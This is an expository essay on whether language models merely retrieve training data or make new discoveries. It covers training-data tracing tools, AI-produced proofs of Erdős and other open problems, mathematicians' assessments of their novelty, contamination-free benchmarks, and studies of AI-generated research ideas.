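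The main problem was that usually only a few words in a document state the fact, and the standard methods dilute their contribution by combining scores from every word. These methods also multiply each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Once a model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the words that state it, so those words add almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, the share of correct documents recovered rose from 1% to 100%.

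Repeated facts are also hard to trace to individual documents, and more accurate calculations wouldn't help. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them should hardly change the answer, so each has little influence on its own even though the model learned the fact from all of them together. Influence functions should therefore work best on facts that appear in very few documents. These obscure facts impress readers most, but a researcher who ranks only a sample of the training data will usually miss the documents that contain them.

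### Matching answers to training text

A simpler approach is to look for the model's words in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The tool compares each reply with 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about four and a half seconds.

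The tracing program is fast because it uses a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. It can find a phrase in this list as quickly as a person finds a name in a directory. For each point in the reply, the program looks for the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about 23 for a typical reply, and shows the user up to ten documents for each.

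In one example, OLMo correctly solved a counting problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One line of its solution calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, and OLMoTrace found that line word for word in the training data. The model may have recalled the line, but it may also have worked it out, since anyone who applies the standard formula will write much the same thing. The match also doesn't show that the rest of the solution was in the data.

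Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the reply or as evidence for it. A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that text, but testing whether it did requires influence estimates or retraining. A match is more conclusive when the passage is long and distinctive, because it is then unlikely to be a coincidence.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence, because the source may use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 points lower than another method's. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other programs also contained.

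In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to trace answers by meaning. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine small open models on them and asked questions about the contents. They also added decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answers. Averaged over plain and disguised questions, the best of eleven standard search methods put a correct source among its top ten documents 37.3% of the time. A program they trained to tell real sources from decoys raised that to 52.2%. It still failed almost half the time, even though the collection was tiny compared with real training data.

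Developers could also build tracing into the model. *DebugLM* (2026) describes models that learn to tag each answer with its training source. This avoids a separate search, but because the model has learned to write the tag, it could be plausible and wrong, like Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. The tag therefore needs checking against a method that doesn't rely on the model's own report.

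Most users can't apply any of these methods to the leading commercial systems because the developers keep the weights and training data private. When GPT-5 produced a proof that Noga Alon had already published, Guruswami and Gopalan couldn't search its training data for Alon's paper, but OpenAI could. If the paper was there, the company could estimate its influence on the proof, or train a smaller model without it and see whether that model still found the argument.

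## When the answer is new

When a model proves a theorem that no one had proved before, it cannot have retrieved the finished proof from its weights or a web page, but it may have retrieved much of the material for it. Mathematicians build proofs from methods, lemmas (smaller results that support the main one) and analogies with other problems, and a model can recall all of these. So it matters how much new work went into combining them.

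### New conclusions from published facts

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described how something new can come entirely from published material. Suppose one paper reports that A affects B, and another reports that B affects C. Anyone who reads both can infer that A may affect C. Swanson called such an inference "undiscovered public knowledge" when nobody has read both papers.

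His best-known example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes contract too much. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients tended to have thicker blood and platelets that clumped together easily. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner, reduced clumping and helped blood vessels relax. Swanson connected the two and suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. He wrote in a later letter that nobody had proposed this before.

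Researchers at Albany Medical College then tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold, but only in patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease.

Anyone could have looked up Swanson's premises, and the inference from them takes one line. The conclusion was still a discovery, and it could have been wrong, because fish oil might have had too small an effect to matter. An answer can therefore be new and useful even if it took very little reasoning.

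The philosopher Margaret Boden, best known for *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, as when a chess player discovers a strong opening move. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's proposal that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring, made when chemists thought of such molecules as open strings.

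Boden also distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. The independent rediscoveries among the early Erdős results could be creative only in the first sense.

### Points one unit apart

The clearest early case of an AI result that no one had found before concerns the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. In its announcement of the result, OpenAI (2026) explains that points in a row give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n.

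Erdős found a better use for the grid. In a large grid, a point has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². You can go five steps straight along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. Distance 65 does better still, with 36 possible moves and about 18n pairs. By choosing the best distance for each size of grid, Erdős got at least

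n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. This grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but only just, since the extra part of the exponent shrinks to zero as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose one that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems.

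*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* gives a simplified version of the proof, with comments from nine mathematicians. We can treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. In this number system, some ordinary primes break into smaller factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying different choices of these factors gives different moves of the same length. Both (2 + i)(2 + i) = 3 + 4i and (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5 have length 5. Erdős used more and more primes of this kind. Each one adds moves but also requires a larger grid, and the two effects almost cancel out.

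The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It used a sequence of systems called number fields, where the numbers in each field have more independent components than those in the last. In suitable fields, a single prime, such as 101, breaks into more factors as the fields grow, so the number of moves increases exponentially. The points come from projecting a bounded region of a many-dimensional grid onto the plane.

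Let f be the number of complex dimensions. The set then has at most A^f points and at least ½B^f pairs at distance 1, where A and B stay the same as f increases. It follows that

number of pairs ≥ ½ n^(log B / log A).

If B is greater than A, the exponent is greater than 1 and does not shrink as the set grows. In the simplified proof, it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, then showed that it can exceed 1 by 0.014.

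### What the mathematicians called new

Most parts of the proof were old. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that suitable sequences of fields exist. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built sequences in which infinitely many primes split as required. The proof's method of counting moves resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and coding theorists had used grids from such fields for decades.

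According to the joint introduction to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the new idea was to let the degree of the field grow without limit. Arul Shankar says the proof departs from Erdős's approach by varying the field instead of the primes and by using fields of growing degree. Number theorists often vary the field, but letting its degree grow is much less common, especially in a problem about a fixed number of dimensions.

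Sawin explains why experts could easily have missed this. The natural generalization is to replace Erdős's number system with another fixed one, but every choice gives the same main rate of growth. Nothing in the calculation suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

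The mathematicians differ in how much credit they give to breadth of knowledge, persistence and invention. Thomas Bloom says a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough of the relevant theory. Few people would have met all four conditions. Bloom thinks AI often gets its most surprising results by combining wide technical knowledge with the patience to follow paths that a person might dismiss. Tsimerman similarly suggests that AI can work on difficult mathematics for longer without being overwhelmed.

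Shankar goes further and says that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He bases this partly on the model's chain of thought, which shows the model trying a wide range of constructions before settling on the crucial one. The public version of that chain is an edited summary, so other readers have less evidence to judge by. Noga Alon calls the result an outstanding achievement on a problem that many excellent researchers had failed to solve, but he does not discuss how the model found the proof.

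Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as the nine spent studying the model's proof. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete.

Timothy Gowers offers a way to make this disagreement more precise. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the best known construction, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. An expert can also do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers suggests a score such as

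difficulty = 2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time it takes to complete the proof once you have the hint. Surprising hints should count for more than their length suggests. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit, but Gowers had never thought of trying it. Wood's imagined experts would have received that hint for free.

Gowers guessed that the hints for this proof would be fairly short. He thought the hints for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof on a related problem, the number of distinct distances, would be quite a bit longer. On this view, the model had an advantage on problems whose solutions combine known ideas in unlikely but not very complicated ways. He still expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be harder to explain away.

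In Boden's terms, the proof combined number theory with geometry and explored a generalization of Erdős's construction. Whether it also changed the rules depends on how broadly you define them. Bloom notes that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, although he expects its ideas to have a major effect on the field. The Decoder reports that a week later, human researchers adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture.

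The use of old material also raised questions about credit. Wood points out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. When a person omits such work, colleagues usually assume the person did not know about it, but a language model is in some sense familiar with all of it. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought indicates that the model probably used work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. If so, the model retrieved some of its most important tools, but no one had published the argument that joined them.

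### A familiar formula in a new place

Daniel Litt, another of the nine, suggests two reasons why a famous problem might have a short solution that nobody has found. Everyone may have settled on the wrong approach, or the solution may need ideas from a field that the people working on the problem do not know well.

Both seem to apply to Erdős problem 1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved in April 2026 in response to a prompt from Liam Price, one of the two enthusiasts behind the Christmas announcement. The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. The conjecture was that if every member a of such a set is very large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over the whole set can't be much more than 1.

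The proof can be presented as a random walk from a number down through its divisors. At 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, the walk divides by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. These are log 2, log 2 and log 3, each divided by log 12, and they add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. If the walk starts at a suitable random point very far up, it visits a large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a).

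Each number the walk visits is a divisor of all the numbers it visited before, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set. This means the probabilities of visiting the different members add up to at most 1, so the sum in the problem can't be much more than 1 either.

The probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists have used since the nineteenth century. Terence Tao judged that everyone who had worked on the problem started with the same standard moves, while the model took another route. The model almost certainly recalled the function, but had to identify that it was useful here.

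### From counterexamples to proofs

Gowers had been relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, without deep insight, though he did not say that this had happened. In July, Claude helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials from 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

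Most results in the following months were not counterexamples. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and that 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examines the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results on these problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. There is therefore no sign that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples.

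One of the October papers proved Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding an approximate solution even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing information that lets someone detect errors by reading only a few symbols.

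The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She would have expected to see the long code or the short code. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it.

Moshkovitz's first impression is good evidence that the code is new, because few people are better placed to recognize an older one. If it is as new as she thinks, it is harder to describe as retrieval than anything in the unit distance proof.

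Other October results combine old and new material. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), often uses a trick from ergodic theory in unexpected places. He found that trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". His own papers also applied the trick repeatedly and were considered research, so the model's use of it is not enough to show that the solutions were merely copied.

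On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement accompanied by a formal proof of 17 million lines. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude is unlikely to have found one in its training text. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account, Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the unit distance result is the simpler example of what a model can do without a person's guidance.

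### What is left of the claim that models only retrieve

These results refute the claim if it means that models can only reproduce stored answers. A weaker version, that models retrieve techniques and recombine them, is probably true of much of the work, including the unit distance proof, but it doesn't distinguish models from people. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, observe that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to a known method.

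To combine techniques, a model also has to choose them, adapt them and notice when they fail. If Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" includes all of this, it no longer predicts that models will fail where people succeed.

One could argue that the models simply tried an enormous number of combinations. OpenAI's largest known effort was its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's system constructed a solution that breaks down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents ran at once and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*).

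Gowers's formula gives a rough idea of how far blind search could get with that budget. The 130 billion tokens are about 2³⁷, so if testing a hint took only one token, the agents could have tried every hint of up to 37 bits. At an estimated one bit per character of ordinary English, that is six or seven words. A real test takes many thousands of tokens, so blind search would cover much less. Scale surely helped, but the agents must also have been good at choosing what to try.

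A better objection, raised by the Navier–Stokes case, is that an answer can exist without being public. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on a closely related fluids problem, and Buckmaster said they had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. He asked whether the new model had been trained on them. OpenAI later said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, and that its researchers and agents had not seen the unpublished work. Nothing contradicts this, but outsiders can't check it.

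OpenAI had also heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems with million-dollar prizes, had been solved. This helped persuade it to try the remaining ones. In Gowers's terms, even the news that a problem can be solved is a hint.

The most plausible remaining doubts concern other parts of research. They are reasonable, but they are not evidence that the models looked up their proofs. People posed nearly all of these problems and decided they were worth solving. Nicholas Williams, also writing for Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians have to think about what the good conjectures should be. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems are only the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding, which would make a proof that nobody can yet follow unfinished.

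### Tests with no published answer

Announcements of individual proofs are a poor measure of ability because companies choose what to announce. Researchers have therefore designed tests using questions whose answers should not be in any training data.

First Proof began in February 2026, when a group of mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved all ten but had never published the proofs, and they kept the answers encrypted while AI companies tried the questions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that their systems had solved about half. Because the companies had run their own systems, outsiders could not be sure how much people had helped.

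For the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting answers without knowing their source, and judged novelty and citations as well as correctness. At least one answer passed on seven of the ten problems. The best model got six or seven right, according to Howlett's June 2026 article, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

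The design rules out recall of the organizers' own proofs, but someone else may have published a similar argument in different words, as happened with many Erdős problems. The questions also needed short proofs that the contributors had already found. That makes the test fair but favours questions that existing methods can answer.

FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that nobody has solved. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his website, looking for those whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. The AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the others solved none.

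These scores do not contradict OpenAI's much longer list of successes. Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting problems he could find, and the ones AI had already solved were no longer available. A model may also find a proof, but the budget may run out while it is translating the proof into Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks a standard result it needs. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, while a success is strong evidence that it can.

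Success would not show how new the ideas were. Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old work. The test will also become less useful once people publish solutions, because those solutions will enter the training data of later models.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check without a proof, such as finding an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. Most leading models scored below 10%, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results. A formula passes if it matches the number up to 20 digits, which is good evidence but not a proof. The researchers show models only the first few digits to discourage them from fitting a formula to the number.

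### A model that stops in 1911

Another approach is to train a model only on text written before anyone had discovered the answer. Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The test would have a known answer but still require a discovery. It could also distinguish recall from progress. In 1911 Einstein published a calculation that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, while general relativity gives about 1.75. A model that recalled the 1911 paper would give 0.83, and one that had found the full theory should give about 1.75.

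But by 1911 many of the pieces were in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that led him to the general theory. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry he would need. The model would have to choose and combine the right pieces, and then find equations that nobody had written down. This would be an extraordinary achievement, but part of it would be the kind of combination Swanson described.

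In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released one such model, talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from English text published before 1931. They showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write others. It managed some very simple ones, mostly by making small changes to the examples. In one case it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. It can't have recalled this from programs in its training text, unless some later text had slipped in.

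Later text does slip into the training data, because a scanned book may have a modern introduction or a library may have recorded the wrong date. For example, talkie had learned about some events after 1930. In the 1911 test, a single stray page on curved space could invalidate a success. The people running the test also know the answer and might give hints without meaning to, as Clever Hans's questioners did. A failure would be hard to interpret as well, because the model might simply be too weak, given that far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from.

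### Research ideas

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. An AI system can propose an experiment in seconds, but only people who know the field can quickly judge whether the idea is new.

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Some wrote proposals, and others reviewed human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale for novelty, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 and the human ones 4.84.

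Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi suspected that reviewers were overlooking sources. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), they gave 50 AI-written research documents to 13 experts and told them to look for the work each one might have come from. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed significantly from one. Automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at finding these cases because the documents described existing methods in new words.

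The two groups of reviewers had different tasks. The first group judged from memory whether an idea seemed new, so they would give a high score to one from a paper they didn't know. The second group assumed that a source existed and searched for it. They could still miss sources, so 24% may be too low. But the figure alone doesn't show that AI proposals are less original than human ones, since people also reinvent old methods, or that the other 76% were worth pursuing.

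In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang examined that question by having 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from an AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work. The AI's ideas had scored higher as proposals, but when reviewers judged the finished projects, their scores fell much further than those of the human ideas and the lead disappeared. An idea can look new in a proposal because the people who tried it found that it didn't work and never published it. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may do better.
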